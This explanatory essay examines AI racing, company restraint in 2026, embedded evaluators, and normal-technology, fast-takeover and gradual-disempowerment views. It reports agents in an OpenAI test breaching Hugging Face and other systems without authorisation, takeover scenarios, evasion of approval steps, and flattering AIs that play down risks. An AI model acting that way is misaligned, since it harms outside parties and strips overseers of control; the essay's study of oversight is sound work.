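Game theorists use a payoff table to describe the pressure to race. Suppose A and B are two companies or countries, and each can restrain itself or race. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

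If B restrains itself, A gets 3 by doing the same and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining itself and 1 by racing. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1, although both would have got 3 by restraining themselves. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the simplest form of the fatalist's case.

Now suppose they agree to hold back, and inspectors catch a cheat with probability q, early enough for the other side to start racing too. A cheat who gets caught ends up with 1, and one who doesn't gets 4. On average cheating is worth

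q × 1 + (1 − q) × 4 = 4 − 3q

Keeping the agreement is worth 3, so cheating on an honest partner doesn't pay if q is more than one third. With q at 80%, the table becomes:

| | B keeps the agreement | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the agreement** | 3, 3 | 0.8, 1.6 |
| **A cheats** | 1.6, 0.8 | 1, 1 |

With inspections, mutual restraint is stable, because neither side gains by cheating while the other holds back. Mutual cheating is also stable, because if A is sure that B will cheat, A still does slightly better by cheating. So inspections give both sides a good outcome that can last, but each side also needs some reason to expect restraint from the other.

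Good inspections reduce how much the two sides need to trust each other. When q, the chance of catching a cheater, is 80%, A should keep the agreement if it thinks there is more than a 12.5% chance that B will. When q is 50%, A needs to think the chance is more than 50%. The Soviet Union could cheat on the biological weapons treaty because q was close to zero.

The top payoff of 4 also assumes that a company can control what it wins. Suppose racing while the other side holds back carries a 40% risk of a catastrophe that leaves everyone with 0. Racing is then worth only 2.4 on average, less than the 3 from joint restraint. If both sides believed this, and each knew that the other did, they could restrain themselves even without inspectors. Grace similarly argued that an arms race is a poor model if winning is likely to kill the winner.

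Companies may still race if each thinks it is the safer one, as Samuel Marks of Anthropic described. A commenter under StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, defended Anthropic by arguing that if the chance of a good outcome is about 80% when Anthropic goes fast and 60% when somebody else does, stopping alone would lower that chance. The conclusion follows from those numbers, but OpenAI could just as easily give itself the 80% and Anthropic the 60%.

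Congress could force all the American companies into the top-left cell by law, but the United States and China have to reach it by agreement.

### What the companies asked for in 2026

In July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, 1,171 employees of the leading companies wrote in a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" AI's acceleration. They accepted the fatalist's description of the race but not the conclusion. They asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately setting the pace of AI development, so that no company or country would have to slow down alone.

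The signers included Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Some had little confidence in the idea. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reported that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked reaction. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI now at the lab Thinking Machines, signed because the statement would create common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Such knowledge helps both sides reach the better outcome in the second game. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing the tools before the government got involved.

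On the day of the letter, Altman said that companies might have to slow down to give society time to adapt (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). In his September essay, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like those in the Hugging Face breach could take over the entire internet.

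Sharma (2026) reported in *From AI race to AI brakes* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had joined Altman and Musk in backing the essay. Altman also promised to let independent evaluators work inside OpenAI with the same kind of access as employees, matching an offer Anthropic had just made for its own company. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed Amodei's whole plan, and that their companies were still investing heavily in stronger models.

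The executives also faced a legal problem. On 18 September, AP reported, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. Amodei had asked for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks. Altman said safety work didn't have to wait for one. Whatever the courts decide, the suit shows that some of the pressure to compete comes from the law, which Congress can change.

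In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) was skeptical of letting companies set their own pace. He agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, and wrote that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, since regulation changes what is profitable. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when it proposed to slow it, and a leader gains from any rule that preserves the current ranking.

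### What they did

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment. Under a new rule, Anthropic also waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the announcement, adds that the company paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

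Anthropic chose to do these things while its rivals were free to continue, contrary to the simplest version of the race game. It is harder to judge how much this set Anthropic back. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but a company can lose six weeks and still compete.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter article, argues that outsiders cannot check the delay because only Anthropic saw the original date. The company had also disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus on 26 October, so the announcement was less new than it seemed. But the article admits that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so some delay probably did happen. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would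 use its computers for later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that somebody inside would expose a fake pause.

Anthropic continued to release models, with Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before it listed its shares. Earlier in the year it had held back a Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei said this probably lost it a significant part of a lead of several months. That delay was longer than the one that made headlines, and it apparently set Anthropic back more.

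The effect on AI progress seems small. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that METR examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If all progress stopped for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year would bring about as much improvement as 92 weeks at the old pace. In practice, progress doesn't stop, because the company can keep improving its existing models. The 14-day rule would add at most about 15% to a three-month generation, and less if older models continue the research in the meantime.

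Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. But an index provider was adding the shares to its global indexes that day, which obliged some funds to buy them, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors view caution.

OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The next day it presented a new personal assistant and other products meant to make AI more independent, and in November it released GPT-6.2 Astra. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, by Freedom Bunker's count. One of its managers had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Hassabis's support for the September essay had no visible effect on Google's schedule.

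### Whether restraint spreads

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei argues that competition can help through what he calls a "Race to the Top". He says that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies, he says, then become much more interested in the practice.

Evaluator access is the best example from 2026 of a practice spreading from one company to another. Anthropic offered access in September, OpenAI's Altman promised within hours to match it, and both companies have since let some evaluators in. The blogger thezvi thought this an excellent commitment but found that neither company was giving evaluators as much access as an employee has, because they would see trade secrets. He also objects that Anthropic pulls its rivals towards superintelligence as well as towards better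 practices, and that it could set a good example from second place. The practices that have spread so far demand little of the companies. No rival has announced that it will copy the 14-day rule or the training delay.

Drago thinks the shortage of talent also lets employees put pressure on companies. Few people can advance the frontier, and Meta reportedly raised its offer to one of them from $1 billion to $1.5 billion. If enough of these people refused to work on something, a company would struggle to replace them. Axios reported that in late November many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believed their strongest internal models could no longer be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Employees' power will shrink as AI takes over more of the research.

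Competition is also only one of Amodei's reasons for continuing. He calls a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build AI first, because AI will bring great benefits, and because he thinks it can be built safely. As thezvi noted, Amodei hasn't said whether he would support a pause that included everyone. If he wouldn't, he is continuing because he prefers to, and the fatalist is wrong to think competition prevents him from stopping.

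In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project takes the opposite view of the same race. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would resume as slowly as the race allowed.

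### What Washington did

The Trump administration mostly left the matter to the companies. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that September's voluntary accord is only a page long and calls for audits and oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", but a moral duty doesn't change a company's payoffs unless the company loses something by breaking it. Amodei said the accord was only a start. David Sacks, Trump's adviser, treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

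*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks had already answered the September essay by saying that companies don't need Washington's permission to slow down. Anthropic's delay proves him right. But a company that slows down alone risks the 0 in the table, and only a government can make the company's rivals slow down too. In August Sacks had compared testing models before release to queuing at the DMV, the American driving-licence office, and predicted that China would win if the United States tried it. *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reported these remarks approvingly. Sacks had therefore used the race with China to reject the one step that companies cannot take for themselves.

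By late October, Washington had largely lost patience with the executives' warnings, and *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported that AI leaders were becoming a political liability. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) observed that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were no new laws and no real enforcement.

The administration took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. In June it had also cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models in a single afternoon. It could have done more but chose not to, and the race with China didn't force it to prefer a voluntary accord to a binding one. Binding rules could have covered testing and reporting while leaving the companies most of their lead.

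The record of 2026 therefore counts against the claim that nobody can choose restraint, since Anthropic and OpenAI both did and gave something up to do it. It gives much more support to a weaker claim, that companies will restrain themselves only as far as they can without losing their place. A six-week delay doesn't show whether a company would give up its lead if it had a good enough reason. January will be a better test, because Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety, and by then its rivals will have had two more months to catch up.

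## The case that many chances to intervene remain

Anthropic's delay affects when its next model will exist. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that most of the decisions that matter come later, when people choose where to use AI and what to let it do. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, and they expect AI to transform the economy over decades, slowly enough for people and institutions to adapt and stay in control.

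### From a new method to a working hospital

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between AI methods, applications and adoption. A large language model is a method, and a program that uses one to read medical records is an application. Adoption happens when hospitals reorganise their work around the program. Methods can improve suddenly, but applications take longer because developers have to deal with mistakes that appear only in real use. Adoption is slowest because people have to change their habits and organisations have to change their rules.

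Epic, a medical software company, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests, then missed two thirds of the cases in real hospitals and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it could partly rely on a diagnosis a doctor had already made. Such mistakes are hard to find in complicated models, which gives buyers a reason to be cautious. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of software to predict how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods.

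Electricity spread slowly for a different reason. Nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, its benefits hardly showed in productivity figures. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned whole factories around production lines and trained their workers differently. Early figures for generative AI fit this pattern. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used it, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

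Each delay is also an opportunity to intervene. Suppose a software firm wants to sell an AI system that sets drug doses in intensive care. The firm has to judge the system safe enough, and a regulator has to approve it. A hospital has to buy it and find an insurer who will cover the system's mistakes. If it harms a patient, a court can award damages, which will make the next hospital more careful. Each of them can refuse or demand changes, and reconsider when they know more. 4o4 AI's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* sums up the idea as "multiple points of leverage".

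Narayanan and Kapoor use self-driving cars to argue that competition can reward caution. Waymo expanded carefully and had the best safety record of the four companies they compared. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notoriously lax. But everyone could see the crashes, and regulators could take away these companies' licences, whereas no American company needs a licence to train a frontier AI model.

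Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to loss of control. They argue that AI becomes dangerous when growing capability gives it power and people then lose control of that power. They would rather keep capable AI from becoming powerful than try to make powerful AI safe, as alignment researchers mostly do. They propose ordinary precautions such as monitoring, automatic cut-offs and limiting each program's access to what it needs. After the flash crash of 2010, for example, when automated trading probably contributed to a sudden plunge in American share prices, regulators introduced new circuit breakers that halt trading.

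A legal scholar's review in Jotwell concludes from this that new laws against the dangers of AGI would be premature because they would aim at the wrong targets. That is nearly the opposite of Hinton's advice to Congress. Narayanan and Kapoor admit some exceptions. They leave out military AI, although a government that fears a rival may be unwilling to adopt it slowly. They also accept that a company could become so large that a single accident would be catastrophic.

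### The 2026 update

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they think the speed at which people and organisations change will determine how quickly AI has its effects. If AI discovers drugs much faster, for example, patients will still have to wait for clinical trials. Kapoor and colleagues want to find out which parts of the trials could go faster, instead of assuming that superintelligence will remove the delay.

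They point out that many AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics make this assumption. The executives conclude that a century of progress will happen in a few years, and the critics conclude that slowing AI is the main way to keep society safe. Fatalists make the assumption too. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing down can buy useful time. But they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they put more weight on resilience, society's ability to withstand harm it fails to prevent.

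The 2025 premise that has held up worst is that risk comes mainly from deployment, so the speed of laboratory progress hardly matters. The Hugging Face breach came out of a test inside OpenAI. If that test counts as a deployment because OpenAI gave the agents tools and a task, then deployment begins inside the company, before any hospital, insurer or regulator has a say.

The 2025 essay also predicted that AI research would be automated gradually. So far there has been no single moment when AI took over the research. But AI's share of the research at Anthropic has grown much faster than most legislatures can respond.

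Another premise, that success at well-defined tasks doesn't guarantee success at messy ones, has held up better. When Kapoor and colleagues had frontier agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. Similarly, in Anthropic's own comparison, its models seldom improved on its researchers' good decisions. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is compatible with this premise, since a computer can check a proof. Still, the rejections are evidence only about the agents tested, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test regularly with newer ones.

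The claim that adoption takes decades also stands, mostly because the essay appeared only 20 months ago, too recently for anyone to have refuted it.

### What intelligence cannot hurry

The physical world could slow down even a superintelligence that needed nobody's permission, as Hendrik Luuk of the drug company Pfizer explains in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*. Archimedes may have been as brilliant as Einstein, but he couldn't have discovered relativity without two thousand years of later mathematics and measurements. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, in 1964 and had to wait until 2012 to detect it. A superintelligence would start with what people know today, and it too would have to wait for experiments before it could produce new physical inventions.

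In Luuk's analysis, a sudden catastrophe requires a chain of events. A superintelligent agent must exist. It must already have the knowledge it needs, or acquire it within about two weeks, and then turn that knowledge into control just as quickly. Luuk uses "control" to mean the set of actions the agent can take. Finally, the agent must misuse that control. If any of these steps takes months or years, people have time to respond.

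To estimate how much intelligence helps, Luuk simulates agents that test ideas one at a time. With probability b, an agent picks the best idea available, and otherwise it picks at random. If a share r of the untested ideas would work, an agent with ability b₁ finds the next useful idea faster than an agent with ability b₂ by this factor:

speed-up = (b₁ + (1 − b₁) × r) / (b₂ + (1 − b₂) × r)

If half the ideas would work, a superintelligence with an ability of 0.9 is only 1.7 times as fast as an ordinary agent with an ability of 0.1, because the ordinary agent does well by guessing. If one idea in ten would work, the superintelligence is 4.8 times as fast, and if one in a hundred would, it is 8.3 times as fast. However few ideas would work, it is never more than 9 times as fast.

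That ceiling comes from the abilities Luuk chose. Against an agent that recognises the best idea about once in a thousand tries, the ceiling is 1,000, and the advantage reached 82 in the simulations. So the formula doesn't show that a superintelligence would be only slightly faster than people. The total times are more informative. Even an agent that always chose the best idea needed 902 units of time to finish in a simulated physical field, where each test took 100 units. It needed 9.4 units in a digital field, where each test took one.

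Waiting for approval also reduces a clever agent's advantage. Suppose it needs 10 days for a project that takes an ordinary agent 90. If both have to wait another 30 days for approvals, the clever agent is three times as fast instead of nine. In one of Luuk's digital simulations, adding ten steps that needed authorisation cut the advantage from 8.6 times to 2.8. This works only if the agent can't get round the approvals.

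Luuk makes an exception for purely digital fields, where an agent can run tests at computer speed and might gain control with only a stolen password. It could then transfer money or take over cloud computers before anyone reacted. The July breach was also purely digital. For the most dangerous actions, Luuk recommends "physics in the loop", such as a physical key or a second person's approval. However, companies have commercial reasons to remove such delays, and the simulations leave out competition.

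The exception is serious because AI research is largely digital. Its experiments need scarce chips, as in the growth model, but they don't require growing cells or building a particle accelerator. Physical limits therefore protect people more from what a superintelligence might do than from its creation.

### What followed the July breach

If AI is a normal technology, people should learn from its accidents, as regulators did after the flash crash. The Hugging Face breach is a good test of whether they do, because it frightened many people without killing anyone.

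The breach led to the warnings, the voluntary accord and, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, a series of admissions about other agents, including the hacking of an Australian government website. In November, while Congress was still arguing about a law, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

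Outside evaluators also began to work inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) recounts that both companies had promised this after details of the breach alarmed the field. Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had let in a team from METR. The company explained that publishing some safety information would help criminals or competitors, so it lets outsiders see the evidence and report their conclusions.

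A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research is checking whether models secretly work against their developers. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, and may set its own priorities within that run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

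The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI. The sources for METR's terms are Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) and NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The sources for Apollo's terms are its own *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* and blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

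| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Four agreed claims about whether models undermine control |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams have | Agreed models and periods |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds on technical, security or intellectual-property grounds |
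| Talking to staff | As freely as with a colleague, outside the excluded subjects | Employees whom OpenAI has approved |
| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can demand cuts in a few categories | Own conclusions, but OpenAI can ask for cuts to confidential evidence |
| Protest | METR may say whether a cut was justified | Apollo may explain how a cut limits its conclusions |
| Power to stop a model | None | None |

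OpenAI agreed not to hide anything merely because it is unflattering. But if an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for such assessments yet and that it expects its relationships with the assessors to deepen.

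Anthropic's terms are better, and they seem to have improved under pressure. Earlier that week Reuters reported that both companies wanted considerable control over what evaluators could publish, though Anthropic had recently become more open. But METR is the only organisation with this much access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. The companies also choose their own evaluators.

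Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, that large banks get whole teams and that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory. A bigger difference is that a bank examiner works for a regulator who can order the bank to stop, whereas METR can only tell the public what it found. The evaluators therefore have no veto, but they could improve other people's decisions. For example, a damning report might persuade Congress to pass a law.

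The learning is also slow compared with AI progress. METR got access three months after the breach, and Apollo's four months can't end before mid-March 2027, eight months after July. If the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, as Anthropic estimates, the newest models will by then handle tasks four times as long as July's could.

People also learned from this failure partly because it had a victim outside OpenAI, which raised the alarm first.

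### A laboratory that is its own customer

People who expect a fast runaway think the most dangerous use of AI may have no outside victim at first and no outside customer. A company that uses a model to build its next model is the developer, buyer and user at once. No regulator has to approve the product and no hospital has to trust it, so the steps that usually slow adoption don't slow this use. By the time the results reach a hospital, they may come from a system several generations beyond any that outsiders have examined.

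Paul Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects AI to start automating AI research within a year or two, as it has already automated mathematics. Christiano helped invent a training technique that made ChatGPT possible, and he led safety at the US government's main AI agency until 2026. He thinks there could soon be billions of agents that are better than the best humans at almost everything, and that a swarm of them might try to overthrow a government as early as 2027. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at about one half if people build AI as fast as they can. He therefore thinks companies should probably slow down now, until they have the security and risk management to slow down more sharply later.

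Christiano also sees the July breach as closer to a takeover than its limited damage suggests. He thinks the agents acted almost as they would in a takeover attempt, except that they didn't treat humans as obstacles or aim for complete control. Slow adoption protects an organisation from AI that it is thinking of buying, but Hugging Face never chose to adopt OpenAI's agents. Organisations need good computer security to protect them from AI that breaks in.

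Many of the decisions Narayanan and Kapoor point to would also have little effect on runaway AGI. A medical regulator who rejects an AI system protects patients, but the company can still use the same model for its research. Even a thousand regulators with great power over their own fields could have almost no influence over what happens in the laboratory.

Even if Christiano is right, outside precautions could still help. An AI that came out of such a laboratory would need computers, money or weapons to do great harm, and people can make those harder to get before it exists. People can also intervene in the laboratory itself, but only those who work at or monitor a handful of companies could do so. That is far fewer decision-makers than in the normal-technology view, which includes hospitals, insurers and courts.

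### What would show who is right

The two camps agree on more than one might expect. In July 2025 some of their members spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. That November, Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland, who worked on *AI 2027*, published a joint statement with Narayanan and Kapoor in Asterisk, titled *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

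They use "strong AGI" for AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply. They agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists. When AI takes over one part of AI research, another part will become the bottleneck, so progress will speed up, but not dramatically. They also agree that if someone builds and deploys strong AGI within a decade, the world will not be normal at all.

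Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can produce strong AGI in a laboratory simply by building bigger models, because it needs long experience of the real world. The *AI 2027* group, by contrast, thought strong AGI would probably arrive within ten years, and its members gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035.

They agree on many policy questions. All of them consider alignment unsolved and want people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They oppose letting current AI control critical systems, such as nuclear weapons or data centres, and they favour independent audits and stronger protection for whistleblowers. They also want governments to watch for a secret intelligence explosion, which even Narayanan and Kapoor think could be catastrophic.

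Both sides forecast that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. That already looks too cautious, because the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came more than two years before that date, though with a mathematician's help. The proof doesn't favour either side, since they shared the forecast. Higher scores on existing benchmarks won't settle the dispute either, because both sides expected AI to match or beat experts on most of those tests within a few years.

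The statement's signatories said they were still working on measures that would tell the two futures apart. Some observations that would do so follow from their positions:

| Observation | If AI is a normal technology | If a fast runaway is coming |
|---|---|---|
| AI does nearly all the research tasks at one company | Progress speeds up moderately, then meets another bottleneck | Progress becomes many times faster |
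| Agents carry out open-ended research | Expert reviewers go on rejecting most of their papers | Reviewers soon accept them regularly |
| A model starts a kind of job that is new to it | It needs long practice in real workplaces | It soon works as reliably as a skilled person |

The evidence on the first of these is ambiguous so far. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has about doubled in speed in a year, while AI has taken over roughly a quarter of the research. As AI's share rises, Narayanan and Kapoor will look right if the pace stays at that level, and Christiano will if it keeps doubling.

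Only people inside the companies can see most of this, so the embedded evaluators are useful to both camps. Narayanan and Kapoor have conceded that their thesis might be wrong, and that this becomes more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. But anyone who waited for evidence of that would have to start building ways to slow AI development just when Christiano expects to need them. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that acting earlier is risky, because drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Audits and whistleblower protection are useful in both cases, so governments can require them without first deciding who is right.

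## Losing control through many small decisions

People could lose control through many small decisions that are each sensible. A bank lets AI approve small loans, a ministry lets it draft regulations, and after enough of these choices people may no longer run much. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen even if no AI ever tries to seize power. People who expect a fast runaway could miss this because they focus on a few large decisions, and so could people who see AI as a normal technology and expect thousands of ordinary ones.

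### Why institutions serve people

The argument starts with why economies, governments and cultures serve people at all. One reason is that people vote and choose what to buy. Another is that institutions need people to do nearly all the work. A company has to pay its workers, who spend their wages on things they want, so other companies make those things. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a ruler who gives a monstrous order depends on thousands of people to carry it out. Culture needs people to create and pass on ideas, and an idea that ruined everyone who held it would tend to die out with them.

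AI could weaken each of these pressures. If it does most jobs better and more cheaply, companies don't need to attract workers, and people without wages matter less as customers. AI can also write songs and news, and keep people company. A government that taxes AI companies and uses AI for office work and policing has less to fear from angry citizens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that taxes on wages fall from 60% of a government's revenue to 10%. A general strike would then threaten a tenth of its revenue instead of most of it.

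People would still have votes, but a loss of influence in one area spreads to others. Companies that grow rich from AI can lobby for rules that let AI do more. Popular culture, increasingly made by AI, can present handing decisions to AI as progress, and voters may come to agree. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people's share of influence shrinks although they may live well, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure what they need, perhaps including food.

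They compare the future state to countries that live on oil revenue. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on the tokens that AI models process, makes the same comparison and claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil money has given citizens fairly comfortable lives but little say in government. They better illustrate relative disempowerment. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is, which supports the paper's advice to pass the tax before governments stop needing their citizens. But Norway still depends on its people's work, so it doesn't show whether a democracy would survive without that dependence.

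Cultural losses may be the hardest to notice. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that people judge cultural change by preferences that culture itself has formed. If AI gradually changed what people wanted, they might never feel a loss, and neither boycotts nor elections would stop the change. The argument is hard to disprove, because even people's contentment could be a sign that their preferences had been changed. Researchers could test part of it by asking people now which changes in their own values they would regret, and asking them again in ten years.

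*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, connects these large changes to individual habits. Teams of people and AI might produce work that reflects human values less well than work people do alone. If the teams are also faster or more capable, competition will spread their work anyway.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. That is a big assumption, because workers who lose their jobs still have votes and would probably use them long before the state stopped needing anybody.

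### Delegating without losing control

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson doubts that people would lose control merely by delegating to AI. He argues that if nobody earned wages, income would go to the people who own the machines. They could have AI invest for them, and voters could tax the proceeds. People would still pay for culture, so they would influence what gets made. He also thinks that refusing to hand decisions to AI that reliably pursues human interests could be a grave mistake, since people are often selfish and incompetent.

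He does expect power to become concentrated. A state that no longer needs most of its citizens may serve only a few owners, executives and officials. But he can't see how the people at the top would lose power too, if they have truthful AI advisers and only a few dozen rivals to reach agreement with. He guesses that all humans losing power to technically aligned AI is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. An ordinary citizen would lose nearly all influence in any of these cases, but the cases differ more for humanity as a whole, because human rulers can change their minds.

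Kulveit replied under Davidson's post that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. Another defender of the paper added that a worker who loses their savings can earn more, but without wages everybody would be in the position of a pensioner, who may starve if they lose their pension.

Kulveit also argued that people can keep formal power while losing real control. British officials collect taxes in the King's name, but the King has little say in how much they collect or where the money goes. A commenter objected that English kings didn't lose their power peacefully, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. The monarchy may therefore be a better analogy for a violent takeover than for a gradual one.

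Competition could push people out of decisions even if AI does what they ask. Suppose two rival companies each decide every week whether people should stay in charge. One tells its AI to make the company as powerful as possible by the weekend. The other gives the same instruction but requires that people stay in charge. The first company will probably win, because its AI works under fewer restrictions. Davidson answers that owners can compete by letting AI make money without supervision and collecting the profits. This works as long as the AI hands the profits over, and the owners could find out if it didn't.

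Davidson also tried to make the strongest case against his own view. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs, selling AIs that flatter their users and play down long-term dangers. These AIs don't seek power, but over 99% of what they produce goes to ends that no human values. People who refuse to use them fall behind, and the rest adopt beliefs that justify the arrangement. He found this scenario more convincing than he had expected but still unlikely, partly because the companies' own employees would want truthful AI.

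He thinks most of the work on this problem can wait, since a gradual process gives people time to understand it and respond. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) give this some support in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* They note that delegation alone isn't permanent disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, a choice of replacements and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The loss becomes permanent only when no realistic way back remains. So to estimate how much people can still steer the outcome, we should count the ways back rather than the delegations. But some of them work only early on. For example, workers can threaten to strike while companies need them, but proof that companies no longer do comes too late to help.

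### Who can say no

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) offers a test for whether an organisation can still reverse course. It defines control as having somebody who can detect serious problems, challenge decisions, stop the AI and undo its effects, and who would face consequences for failing to act. A company with a working off switch has technical control, but it has institutional control only if an identifiable person has the information, authority, independence and time to use the switch. On this account, organisations lose control by giving it away "one delegation at a time", not because AI takes it.

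The Hugging Face breach shows that detecting a problem requires both seeing the evidence and understanding it. OpenAI's engineers had seen some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July, so for about two months they had evidence that no one could have used to justify a decision.

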